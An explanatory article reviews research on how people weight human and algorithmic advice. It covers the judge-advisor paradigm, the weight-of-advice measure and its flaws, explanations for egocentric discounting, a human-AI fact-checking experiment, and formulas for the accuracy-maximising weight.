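# How people weight algorithmic advice, and when they discount or ignore it

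## What are advice discounting and disregard, and how are they measured?

Advice discounting means giving advice some weight in a decision, but less than a stated standard calls for. Disregard means receiving advice and deciding exactly as before. Psychologists have studied both since the 1990s, mostly by asking people to estimate calories, dates or distances and then showing them someone else's estimate. Researchers now use the same methods to study how people respond to forecasting formulas, medical risk calculators and chatbots, so flaws in the measures also affect the findings about algorithms.

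The usual standard is equal weighting, in which a person's own opinion and the advice each count for half. A more demanding standard is the weight that would make the final answer as accurate as possible, which depends on how good the advice is. Someone who puts less than half the weight on poor advice has discounted it by the first standard but may still have been right to do so.

### The judge-advisor system

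Most experiments on the subject use the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The "judge" is the person making the decision. The judge estimates an unknown quantity, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. Researchers can calculate the influence of the advice from these three estimates.

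Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, describe a typical experiment, published by Yaniv and Kleinberger in 2000. Students answered 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Dead Sea scrolls were discovered. They then saw another estimate for each question, whether they wanted it or not, answered again, and earned a small bonus for accuracy. They could not talk to the advisor. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, found the same features across the field. Of the 143 studies they reviewed, 81.8% used laboratory experiments, usually with anonymous advisors and decisions that took minutes. Field studies of advice in organisations mostly ask managers afterwards how much advice they sought, and a weight can't be calculated from their answers.

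Kämmer and colleagues define advice as any opinion or information that one person shares with another who faces a particular decision. Researchers have since put software in the advisor's place. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) traces this change through work on algorithms and chatbots. An algorithm's output counts as advice when it bears on a decision that a person still makes. For example, a general practitioner is in a judge-advisor system when they estimate a patient's chance of having cancer, see the figure from a risk formula and then revise their estimate. So is a court judge who reads a risk score before deciding on bail, or someone who asks ChatGPT about a moral dilemma before making up their mind. A spam filter that deletes messages without asking anyone doesn't give advice, because no person makes the decision.

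### The weight of advice

The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the initial estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a person first estimates 200, sees advice of 300 and settles on 230. The person moved 30 of the 100 units toward the advice, so the weight is 30/100, or 0.30. If the advice is 100 and the final estimate is 170, both differences are negative and the weight is still 0.30. The weight has no units, so researchers can compare a task in calories with one in kilometres.

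The formula can also be turned round, as Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, do, so that the final estimate becomes a weighted average of the other two:

final = weight × advice + (1 − weight) × initial

In the example, 0.30 × 300 plus 0.70 × 200 equals 230. A weight of 0 means that the person kept their initial estimate, 1 means that the final estimate equals the advice, and 0.5 means that the person gave the advice and their initial estimate equal weight. Averages in published studies are usually below 0.5, and researchers call this tendency to favour one's own opinion "egocentric discounting".

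Moving halfway toward the advice gives every opinion equal weight only when the advice is a single opinion comparable to one's own. Løhre and Halkjelsvik give the example of advice that is the mean of four independent people's estimates. For all five opinions to count equally, the advice should get a weight of 0.8, so a person who moves halfway has discounted it. The problem is greater with algorithms, because a formula fitted to thousands of past cases is hardly comparable to one person's opinion. A weight of 0.5 on such a formula could be too high or too low, and one cannot tell which from the weight alone.

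### Decline, compromise or adopt

When the average weight is 0.30, often hardly anyone has moved about a third of the way toward the advice. People tend to decline the advice (a weight of 0), adopt it (a weight of 1), or compromise somewhere in between. Løhre and Halkjelsvik note that the distribution of weights often has three peaks, at 0, 0.5 and 1. Here are three invented groups of ten people, all of whom start at 200 and receive advice of 300.

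| Group | Decline (stay at 200) | Compromise | Adopt (move to 300) | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10, all at 230 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.30 |
| C | 5 | 4, all at 250 | 1 | 0.30 |

The average final estimate is 230 in every group, but nobody in groups B and C gives that answer. This difference matters when trying to change how people use advice. Everyone in group A gives the advice some weight but is cautious, so better evidence of its quality might move them all a little further. In group B, seven people give the advice no weight and three adopt it completely. If the advice is badly wrong, everyone in group A ends up with a small error, while those three people in group B take on the full error.

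Real data look more like group C than group A. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, had students estimate the calories in various foods and then showed them five other people's estimates. The students kept their initial estimate in 52.5% of cases. People also differ in stable ways. Schultze et al. (2018) cite earlier work by Soll and Larrick in which some participants frequently ignored the advice, others consistently averaged it with their own estimate, and others mixed the two. Schultze et al. conclude that the average advisee is a poor model of any individual.

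Himmelstein built a "dual-hurdle" statistical model around this pattern. In statistics, a hurdle is a threshold that an observation has to clear before a continuous scale applies to it. This model has one hurdle at 0 and one at 1.

In the first stage the person makes a discrete choice among declining, adopting and compromising. The model gives each option a probability:

P(decline) = e^a / (1 + e^a + e^b)

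P(adopt) = e^b / (1 + e^a + e^b)

P(compromise) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and a and b are scores the researcher estimates from features of the situation, such as the distance between the advice and the initial estimate or the advisor's competence. A higher a makes declining more likely relative to compromising, and a higher b does the same for adopting. With a at 0.22 and b at −1.39, the probabilities are about 0.50 for declining, 0.10 for adopting and 0.40 for compromising, which match group C.

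Only people who compromise reach the second stage, where they choose a weight between 0 and 1. The model draws that weight from a Beta distribution, which covers that interval and has two parameters, the mean and the precision, which sets how tightly the weights cluster around the mean. With a mean of 0.5 and high precision, nearly all compromisers choose a weight near 0.5. With the same mean but a precision of 2, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

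The average weight over everyone then follows from the two stages:

average weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × mean weight among compromisers

For group C this is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.5, or 0.30. Suppose a new label on the advice raises the average to 0.40. This could happen because one of the five decliners becomes an adopter, which gives 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.5, or because the four compromisers move three quarters of the way instead of half, which gives 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.75. Comparing averages cannot distinguish these two changes, but the dual-hurdle model can because it estimates the label's effect on each stage separately.

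Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed older data and showed that separating the stages matters. An experiment by Logg, Minson and Moore had found that people gave more weight to algorithmic than to human advice. This difference arose in the first stage, where people adopted the algorithm's answer outright more often. They did not give it more weight when they compromised. In a study of estimated distances between European capitals, decisions to decline advice explained the low weight on advice close to the person's own estimate, while the general tendency to favour one's own opinion came from the averaging stage.

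The frequency of each response varies a good deal across studies. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues fitted the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most frequent response overall and full adoption was relatively rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first stage as a low-effort decision and the second as a high-effort judgement. This description needs caution because the model uses only the estimates, which don't measure effort. Someone who thinks hard about the advice for a minute and then keeps their initial answer has the same weight, 0, as someone who never read it.

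### Flaws in the ratio

The weight of advice is a fraction whose denominator is the difference between the advice and the initial estimate, so it is undefined when the two are equal, and small revisions can produce extreme values when they are close. A person who starts at 200, sees advice of 202 and rounds the final answer to 205 has a weight of 2.5. A final answer of 199 would give a weight of −0.5. If the advice had been 300, moving from 200 to 205 would have given a weight of 0.05.

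Values can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, when people move past the advice or away from it. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found such values in less than 5% of cases and followed the common practice of truncating them, counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Other researchers delete extreme values as outliers. Both methods can bias the results. If two people ignore the advice but enter their final answers carelessly, one might score −0.2 and the other 0.2. Their average is correctly 0, but truncation raises it to 0.1, which wrongly suggests that the advice influenced them. Truncation also enlarges the peaks at 0 and 1, which the dual-hurdle model is meant to explain, because someone who moved away from the advice, for example, is counted as not having moved.

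Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose replacing the ratio with a regression weight. They treat the final estimate as a weighted sum of the advice and the initial estimate plus random error, and estimate the weight from many answers at once, allowing for differences between people and between questions. An answer where the advice equals the initial estimate leaves the ratio undefined, but the regression can include it, although it adds no information about the weight. A regression weight is still a kind of average, so a person who declines the advice half the time and adopts it half the time gets the same weight as one who always moves halfway towards it.

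When advice is close to a person's initial estimate, a weight of 0 may not mean that the person disregarded it. Schultze and colleagues asked 27 students to estimate 60 airline distances between European Union capitals. The students believed that the advice came from a competent earlier participant, but a computer generated it by adding or subtracting between 5% and 75% of the student's own initial estimate. When the advice was closest, students left their answer unchanged about 80% of the time, but they became more confident in it. The gain in confidence shrank as the advice moved further from the initial estimate, and disappeared once the gap reached about 35 to 40%. These students used the advice as confirmation, which the weight of advice does not capture. A second experiment, with calorie estimates, showed the same pattern.

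In the study, people gave little weight to advice that was very close to their initial estimates. The weight rose steeply as the advice became more distant, then declined slowly, even though the absolute size of people's revisions kept growing. Two experiments can therefore report different average weights simply because the advice in one was further from what people already thought. A fair comparison of human and algorithmic advisors has to hold this distance constant, or at least adjust for it.

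Asking people for an initial estimate might itself commit them to it, and outside the laboratory people seldom write down an answer before they look at the advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested whether this request caused people's attachment to their own view. In their first study, one group gave an initial calorie estimate before seeing the advice. Another group saw only the advice, with a letter in place of the food's name, so it could not form its own view. The group that didn't know the food was more accurate, with an average error of 66.0 calories against 76.2, because it weighted the opinions more evenly. In the second study, nobody had to give an initial estimate, and the group that knew the food still did worse, with an error of 76.0 against 66.1.

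People used advice poorly once they knew what the food was, presumably because they form an estimate in their heads even when no one asks for one. This is somewhat reassuring about the standard design, but the weight on advice can't be calculated without an initial estimate. The second study could therefore compare accuracy but could not show that the weight was the same.

Repeated use of one algorithm creates a different problem with the starting point. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports that people who saw an algorithm's risk assessment on every case learned to imitate it, so their initial predictions resembled its past ones. For example, a person who would originally have estimated 200 might estimate 260 after weeks with the tool, then see advice of 300 and settle on 270. The formula gives a weight of 10/40, or 0.25, but measured from the original 200, the person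 has moved 70% of the way to the advice. In a long experiment, a low weight can therefore mean that people have already absorbed much of the algorithm's advice.

### Yes-or-no decisions and workplace records

Many decisions have no intermediate answers between a person's initial choice and the advice. A defendant goes free or stays in jail, and a doctor orders the test or does not. For such choices, researchers use the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their initial answer to adopt the advice. The natural denominator is the number of cases in which the initial answer and the advice disagreed, since people can only switch in those cases. Suppose a person decides 100 cases, agrees with the algorithm from the start in 70, and switches in 9 of the remaining 30. The switch fraction is 9/30, or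 30%. Dividing by all 100 cases would give 9% for the same behaviour.

Switching is a coarse measure because it misses changes in confidence that don't change the answer. For example, a person might go from 95% to 55% sure of an answer after the advice without switching. The fraction also doesn't measure whether people were right to switch, since the nine switches might be the nine cases where the algorithm was wrong. Measuring appropriate reliance is harder than measuring reliance, as the same work on overreliance acknowledges, because it requires knowing when people should have followed the advice.

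Some experimenters show participants the advice only when it contradicts their first choice. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), which concerns choices between two options, did this after a pre-study in which none of the ten students changed an answer that matched the model's.

The design saves time, but it doesn't capture how agreement from the model can raise participants' confidence. Participants also knew that they would see advice only when the model disagreed with them, so seeing any advice warned them that they might be wrong.

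Workplaces rarely record a person's initial answer. Their systems usually store the recommendation and the final decision, from which an analyst can calculate an adherence rate, the share of recommendations that people follow, and an override rate, the share that they decide against. These rates are useful for running an operation, but they don't measure influence, because people often reach the same answer as the algorithm on their own. In the example of the 100 cases, the final decision matched the recommendation 79 times, but 70 of those decisions would have matched without the advice. The advice changed only nine decisions, so the adherence rate of 79% overstates its influence.

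A model of court risk scores in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes the point exact. Each judge has a default decision, the one that he or she would make without the score. On any given case the judge follows the recommendation with some probability, the judge's responsiveness, and otherwise makes the default decision. Since the default will sometimes match the recommendation anyway, responsiveness is only a lower bound on how often judge and recommendation agree:

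agreement = responsiveness + (1 − responsiveness) × chance that the default matches

With a responsiveness of 0.30 and defaults that match the recommendation 70% of the time, agreement is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70, or 79%. To calculate responsiveness from agreement, an analyst has to know how often the defaults match. The cleanest way to find out is to withhold the recommendation in a random share of cases, let the algorithm compute it unseen, and compare it with the judge's decision. The resulting estimate may still depend on the share of cases in which judges see recommendations. In one version of the model, judges become more responsive as that share grows, so a trial that shows recommendations for half the defendants would understate the influence they would have if shown for all.

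Adherence can also overstate how much the advice persuaded people. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models decision makers for whom deviating from a recommendation has a downside. For example, a judge may fear the repercussions of releasing a defendant whom the algorithm recommended jailing, and so may follow the recommendation despite knowing something the algorithm does not that suggests the defendant is low-risk. The recommendation then changes the judge's decision but may not change the judge's opinion of the defendant.

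Override logs can misrepresent how much people use advice. If a shop manager who would have ordered 60 units sees a recommendation of 100 and orders 80, the log shows an override, even though the manager gave the advice a weight of 0.5. If a colleague had already planned to order 100 and does so, the log shows full adherence, but the weight of advice is undefined because the advice matched the original plan.

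## How much weight do people give advice, and why not more?

In judge-advisor experiments, people typically move their estimates between a fifth and two fifths of the way toward the advice. Researchers have known this since the 1990s and have a fair idea of when people give advice more or less weight, but they are less sure why the weight is so low. Direct tests have found several plausible explanations inadequate, and the reason may differ between amateurs and professionals.

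### The size of the effect

In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave people low, medium or high levels of training on an estimation task, then stopped giving them feedback and offered them advice instead. On average, participants moved about 20 to 30% of the way toward the advice. Harvey and Fischer found signs of three motives for taking it. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, as if they were reluctant to reject help completely. Everyone took more advice from advisors with more experience than they had, and the amount grew with the gap in experience, which suggests that they were trying to improve their answers. On the most important judgements, experienced participants took about twice as much advice, apparently to share responsibility for any mistake. People may therefore give advice a small positive weight out of politeness, even if they don't think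 it is any good.

Later studies have produced somewhat higher figures. In a meta-analysis of 346 effects from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people, the average weight was 0.39. Information about the advisor made the most difference. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor was described as low in quality, for example as a novice, and 37% when the description was neutral, such as "another participant", though the evidence for a difference between these two is mixed. They moved 48% of the way for an expert or for the average of several people's estimates. So even advice that people have good reason to think better than their own estimate gets slightly less than half the weight.

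The type of question also mattered, at least when people had no information about the advisor's quality. They moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. Age, gender and the individualism of a country's culture did not predict how much weight people gave advice, although very few of the studies included children or people over 65.

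The true average is probably a little below 0.39, because studies with low weights seem to be missing from the published record and truncating negative weights to 0 raises the average. Helmer and colleagues found that the balance between compromising and declining varied widely between people and between studies, so an explanation of the low average has to cover both people who move a little toward the advice and people who don't move at all.

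### Knowledge and distance

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, studied who discounts advice most and what advice they discount most. In the first of three studies, 30 students estimated the dates of historical events and then saw another student's estimate for each. The advisors were slightly more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 49.6 years against 56.1, so participants had no general reason to favour their own estimates. They still gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. The more accurate half of participants gave it a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half, which suggests that people have some sense of how much they know, even if they overestimate it.

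The advice still helped, cutting the average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years. Yaniv used the correct answers to calculate the best weight for each question. These weights averaged 0.44, which was 0.17 more than participants gave the advice. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced the remaining error by only about 3 to 6%, a reduction that was not statistically significant. People in this study gained much more accuracy by considering the advice than they lost by giving it too little weight.

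The other two studies varied how far the advice was from the student's own answer. In one, a computer picked the advice from 120 real estimates, and it was on average 24, 50 or 94 years away. In the other, the computer made up the advice by adding or subtracting 15 to 20, 40 to 45, or 70 to 75 years. The average weights were as follows.

| Advice | Students | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
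| Real estimates | More accurate | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real estimates | Less accurate | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Made-up estimates | More accurate | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Made-up estimates | Less accurate | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

In both studies, the more accurate students gave less weight to distant advice. Yaniv compares this to research on persuasion, in which people absorb a slightly different opinion but question the source of a very different one. If you think a town is 10 miles away and someone says 15, you might adjust your guess, but if they say 80, one of you must be badly wrong and you might doubt them instead.

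On the questions with real advice, the more accurate students' initial estimates were off by 35 years on average, so advice 94 years away from their estimate was likely to be worse than their own. The less accurate students were off by 64 years on average, so distant advice could easily have been better than their own estimates, and they gave it a weight of 0.49. Some of the effect of distance may therefore be good judgement about who is likely to be mistaken.

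Schultze and colleagues found, using airline distances, that people also give little weight to advice that nearly matches their own answer. Yaniv's made-up advice was never close enough to show this effect. Close advice mostly makes people surer of their answer, so the low weight does not seem to reflect distrust. Rebholz (2022) also found this gain in confidence when participants could decide how much advice to collect. It is harder to explain why people change their answers so little when the advice differs substantially from their own view.

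### Rival explanations

Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed in 2000 that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. Suppose a student dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 because of something they remember about the British Empire. They can judge how good that reason is. The advisor answers 1830 without giving reasons, so that answer looks weaker to the student even if the advisor had better reasons.

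If this explanation is right, people who know more should give advice less weight, because they can recall more evidence for their own answer. Yaniv's more accurate students did give it less weight. People should also give more weight to advice that points toward the truth than to advice that points away from it, because they can recall some support for it. In the study with made-up advice, the more accurate students gave intermediate-distance advice a weight of 0.33 when it pointed toward the truth and 0.23 when it pointed away. Yaniv argues that simple vanity would not make the weight depend on what people know in this way. The explanation also implies that people should discount advice less when they lose access to their original reasons or learn more about the reasons behind the advice. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, start from the same idea and treat collecting more advice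 as a way to reduce the imbalance.

People may also discount advice because they are overconfident. Many people believe they are better than average at many things, and someone who thinks they are better than the advisor will favour their own answer. If so, a person who rates the advisor as an equal should give both opinions the same weight.

Liberman (2011) also mentions anchoring, in which people start from a number, which here would be their own first estimate, and adjust too little from it. Anchors usually have only short-lived effects, so discounting caused by anchoring should fade if people do something else between making the estimate and receiving the advice. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, point out that people still favour their first estimate after several other tasks.

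Trouche and colleagues prefer an explanation based on caution. Other people have their own interests and may mislead us, so it makes sense to favour what we already believe unless we have grounds to trust the source or hear a good argument. They suggest that humans evolved to do this by default. If so, people would discount advice immediately, even when they have no reasons of their own and do not think they are better than the advisor.

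### Putting the explanations to the test

Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared people who revised their own estimate after seeing someone else's with people who combined the estimates of two others. Both groups got the same feedback on the accuracy of past judgements. Participants often ignored the advice when one of the estimates was their own, but averaged when neither was, so people evidently know how to average and are willing to do it.

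Soll and Mannes also tested whether people discount advice because they have access to the reasons behind their own estimates, or because they overrate their own ability. To test the first explanation, they removed the cues on which participants had based their estimates. This should have weakened participants' attachment to those estimates, but they discounted the advice as much as before. Participants did overrate their ability relative to the advisors', but they still favoured their own answers after Soll and Mannes adjusted for this. Neither factor was enough to explain the discounting, though either could add to it.

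In Trouche and colleagues' first experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw what they believed were other participants' answers. On one question, the experimenters presented each person's real answer as the advice and an arbitrary number as their earlier answer. The 76 people who did not notice the switch gave their real answer a weight of only 0.39, favouring the arbitrary number. If people weighed opinions by the reasons they could recall, they should have favoured their real answer.

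They did give it more weight than advice on the other questions, which got a weight of 0.23 even though it was the correct answer. Trouche and colleagues suspected that the number felt familiar. In a second experiment, they swapped two of each person's real answers between questions so that both numbers were familiar, and the weight fell to 0.26.

People might still have made up reasons for whatever answer they thought was theirs. To check this, Trouche and colleagues asked participants in another version to answer as quickly as possible, and the weight on swapped questions was 0.22. This evidence is weaker because only 37 people missed the switch, and they still took 5.4 seconds per answer (compared with 6.3 without the time pressure), which is long enough to think of a reason. The experiments also don't rule out that people anchored on the number the screen labelled as their own.

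People give advice less weight when they have reason to distrust the advisor. In an experiment in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, 17 participants estimated dates with help from two advisors. They were told that one would give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them, but the computer generated both advisors' answers in the same way. Even when participants rated the advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the trustworthy advisor and 0.48 if it came from the suspect one. The sample is tiny, but an earlier run of the same design gave the same result. *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* reports simulations in which a tendency to discount advice could evolve even when harmful advice was rare, so people might be cautious even in a laboratory where nobody is trying to fool them.

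In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) found that people discounted information from others even when they had almost no reason for caution. The researchers asked 500 adults in Chennai, India, to guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. Some participants made two sets of random draws from the urn themselves, while others made one set and had to learn about the second from a partner. The partners split the earnings from a randomly chosen guess, so neither gained by misleading the other. A ball is equally informative whoever draws it, so participants should have given their partner's draws the same weight as their own.

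After people talked to their partner, their guesses responded 54% less to the partner's draws than to their own. The gap was 87% when the experimenter told them what the partner had drawn, so poor communication was not the cause. In a second experiment, with 292 adults, participants sat beside their partner and watched the partner's draws, yet still responded 41% less to them than to their own. Neither lack of access to the partner's reasons nor doubts about the partner's honesty or skill can explain this. An evolved habit of caution that applies even where it makes no sense could still explain it, but such a flexible explanation is hard to test.

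The gap was smaller, at 17%, among 4,489 people in Britain and the United States who did the task online. It shrank to 4%, which was not distinguishable from zero, when participants did not have to click a button to produce their own draws. Doing something to get information seems to make people value it more. Participants were mostly unaware of this. The 77% who said they had treated both sets of draws the same still responded 15% less to their partner's draws.

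These gaps imply rough weights. A person who responds 41% less to a partner's information gives it 0.59/1.59, or 0.37, of the total weight, which is close to the average in advice experiments. A 17% gap gives 0.83/1.83, or 0.45. If the 17% online figure is the better guide, people's preference for information they found themselves explains some, but less than half, of the shortfall from equal weighting.

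### The fact-checking experiment

People who respond too little to an algorithm may be underrating it or overrating their own knowledge. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tried to distinguish these explanations in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026).

In July 2024, researchers recruited 1,501 American adults, who each judged whether 30 statements taken from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw the probability that it was true according to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, which had no internet access. They also got a link to a Google search, and gave their own probability on a slider. The researchers had calibrated the AI's probabilities, so that about 70% of the statements scored 0.7 were true, and they explained this to participants. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probabilities improved their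 chance of winning $20. They saw the right answer after every statement.

Participants gave no estimate before seeing the AI's, so the experiment has no weight of advice. Agarwal and colleagues instead measured V(x), the share of statements that people classified correctly when the AI's probability was x. They compared it with the accuracy of someone who just copies the AI:

accuracy from copying = max(x, 1 − x)

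If the AI gives a statement a 24% chance of being true, a person who answers "false" will be right 76% of the time. Participants answered correctly about 73% of the time. They would have been more accurate if they had always copied the AI, so they responded too little to it.

Overall, participants got 73.5% of statements right, about the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%). But they did worse than the AI when it gave a statement a probability of being true below 0.33 or above 0.69, and better when the probability was in between. At 0.5, where copying the AI is no better than guessing, they were right 62% of the time. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certain to be true than when it gave a probability of 0.5.

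This pattern suggests letting the AI decide alone when its probability is below 0.33 or above 0.69, and having people decide the other cases with the AI's assessment in front of them. In September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested this arrangement against four others, with new participants who judged 40 statements each. The last row of the table is calculated from the AI's scores.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
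|---|---|---|
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People | One of three AI scores (low, middle, high) | 72.5% |
| People | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the share of true statements among their cases | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% |
| AI | – | 73.3% |

The recommended division of statements between people and the AI performed best, but also showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all the benefit came from assigning each statement to whichever of them was better at judging it. Seeing the probability did help when people had to judge every statement themselves, and a rough three-level version worked as well as the exact number.

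Agarwal and colleagues then asked what would happen with a better model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of statements correctly with web search. They combined its scores with the human responses from 2024 and estimated that the best division of statements between people and the model would still give people 13.9% of them, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Having people decide every statement with the model's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. This assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

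To find out why people responded too little, the researchers estimated how participants combined the AI's probability with their own evidence. A simple version of the model uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log-odds of final answer = b × log-odds from AI + c × log-odds from own evidence

If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, the correct values of b and c are both 1. A b below 1 means the person underrates the AI, and a c above 1 means they overrate their own evidence. For the fact-checkers, b was 0.8 and c was 1.6.

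Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, while the person's own search suggests 30%. Combining the two correctly gives 63%, so the person should answer "true". Using the fact-checkers' values gives 44%, so the person answers "false". The fact-checkers took the AI's number almost at face value but treated a quick search as much stronger evidence than it was.

In the full analysis, correcting how participants used the AI's probability would have raised their accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, while correcting their overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7, out of a possible 2.2. Their overconfidence also showed in a simpler check, where 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. This differs from the overconfidence Soll and Mannes tested, because a person can accept that the advisor is better in general and still read too much into the evidence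 in front of them.

The split between the two causes is less certain than the finding that people responded too little. Nobody can observe what a participant would have thought without the AI, so Agarwal and colleagues inferred it from the condition in which people did not see the AI's probability for each statement. They had to assume that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and that seeing the AI's probability changes a person's own evidence only by changing how much effort they put in. They did not preregister this part of the analysis.

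An earlier study by Agarwal and other co-authors (2023) found the reverse among professional radiologists. Their b was 0.26 and their c was 0.87, so they gave the AI far too little weight but did not overrate their own reading of the scan. With those values, the person in the example above would arrive at 41% and again answer "false". Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. Expertise may not be the only reason for the difference, because the fact-checkers had unusually good grounds to trust the AI. They knew it was calibrated and saw the right answer every time.

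## When is it right to discount or ignore advice?

People are right to give advice less than half the weight when it is less accurate than their own estimate, and right to ignore it when it also adds nothing to what they already know. A formula makes both conditions exact, but using it requires knowing how accurate each source is and how correlated their errors are. People seldom know either, so they rely on simpler habits. They may also have a personal reason to resist advice that would improve the decision, if following it would make them look dispensable.

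### The accuracy-maximising weight

Suppose that neither the person nor the advisor tends to guess too high or too low, so that their errors average out to zero over many questions. Let s be the spread (standard deviation) of the person's errors and a the spread of the errors in the advice. Let r be the correlation between the two, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. When the person gives the advice a weight of w, the squared spread of the errors in the final estimate is

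w²·a² + (1 − w)²·s² + 2·w·(1 − w)·r·s·a

The first term comes from the advice, the second from the person's own estimate and the third from the errors they share. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes the total as small as possible:

ideal weight = (s² − r·s·a) / (s² + a² − 2·r·s·a)

Suppose a person's errors have a spread of 20 and an algorithm's errors have a spread of 10. If the errors are unrelated, the ideal weight on the algorithm's advice is 400/500, or 0.8. The final estimate then has an error spread of 8.9, slightly better than the algorithm alone. A weight of 0.3, which is typical of the experiments, gives a spread of 14.3, so the person gets only about half of the available improvement.

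Discounting advice loses much less accuracy when the advisor is no better than the person. If both have an error spread of 20, the ideal weight on the advice is 0.5, which reduces the spread to 14.1, while a weight of 0.3 reduces it to 15.2. This helps explain why Yaniv's students, whose advisors were about as good as they were, lost so little accuracy by favouring their own answers. The same habit loses more accuracy as the advice gets better.

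Now suppose the correlation in the first example is 0.5. The ideal weight becomes 300/300, or 1, so the person's own estimate adds nothing. This correlation could arise if there were four equally good, independent clues to the answer, and the person had one of them while the algorithm averaged all four. The advice would already include everything the person knows, so the best response would be to adopt it.

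If the person has all four clues and the advisor has only one of them, the ideal weight on the advice is 0. The person should ignore the advice, even though it is honest and would help someone who had none of the clues.

Whatever the correlation between the two sets of errors, the ideal weight on advice is below one half only when the advice is less accurate than the person's own estimate. The weight reaches 0 when the correlation equals s/a, the size of the person's errors divided by the size of the advisor's. If the advisor's errors are twice as large as the person's but unrelated to them, the advice should still get a weight of 0.2, so being more accurate than an advisor does not by itself justify ignoring the advice.

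### Averaging, choosing and weighting

Soll and Larrick (2009) compared two strategies that don't require working out an ideal weight. A person can average their own estimate with the advice, or choose whichever seems better, which means either ignoring the advice or adopting it. In their PAR model, which strategy works better depends on the probability that the person identifies the better judge, the difference in accuracy between the judges, and the redundancy of the two estimates, meaning how much information they share.

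Whether averaging beats choosing one source depends on how accurate each source is, how correlated their errors are, and how often someone picks the better one. Suppose the person's errors have a spread of 20 and the algorithm's have a spread of 10. If the errors are unrelated, averaging gives a spread of 11.2, and someone would have to pick the better source about 92% of the time for choosing to beat averaging on squared error. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging gives 13.2 and the required success rate falls to 75%. If the errors are unrelated but the algorithm's spread is 15, averaging gives 12.5, which is better than always choosing the algorithm.

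Averaging is therefore the better strategy in most situations. Choosing one source works better when that source is much more accurate and easy to identify, especially if both sources share a bias, because averaging can't cancel an error that both make. Yet in Soll and Larrick's four experiments, people chose one source in close to 50% of cases and averaged in only about 20%. Some people who leave their answer unchanged may be trying to pick the better source and picking the wrong one.

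In the remaining cases, more than 30%, people gave the two estimates unequal weights, a strategy the PAR model leaves out. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out how well it performs when people misjudge their own ability. They assumed unrelated errors, so the ideal weight depends only on m, the advisor's squared error spread divided by the person's. The person misperceives this ratio by a factor p:

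weight given to advice = 1 / (1 + p·m)

At p = 1 the person gets the ratio right, and above 1 they overrate themselves. The table applies this model to a person with an error spread of 20 and a p of 3. It gives the error spread of the final estimate, so lower is better.

| Error spread of the advice | Ideal weighting | Averaging | Weighting with p = 3 | Choosing with p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
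| 10 | 8.9 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 13.7 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 15.8 | 20.0 |
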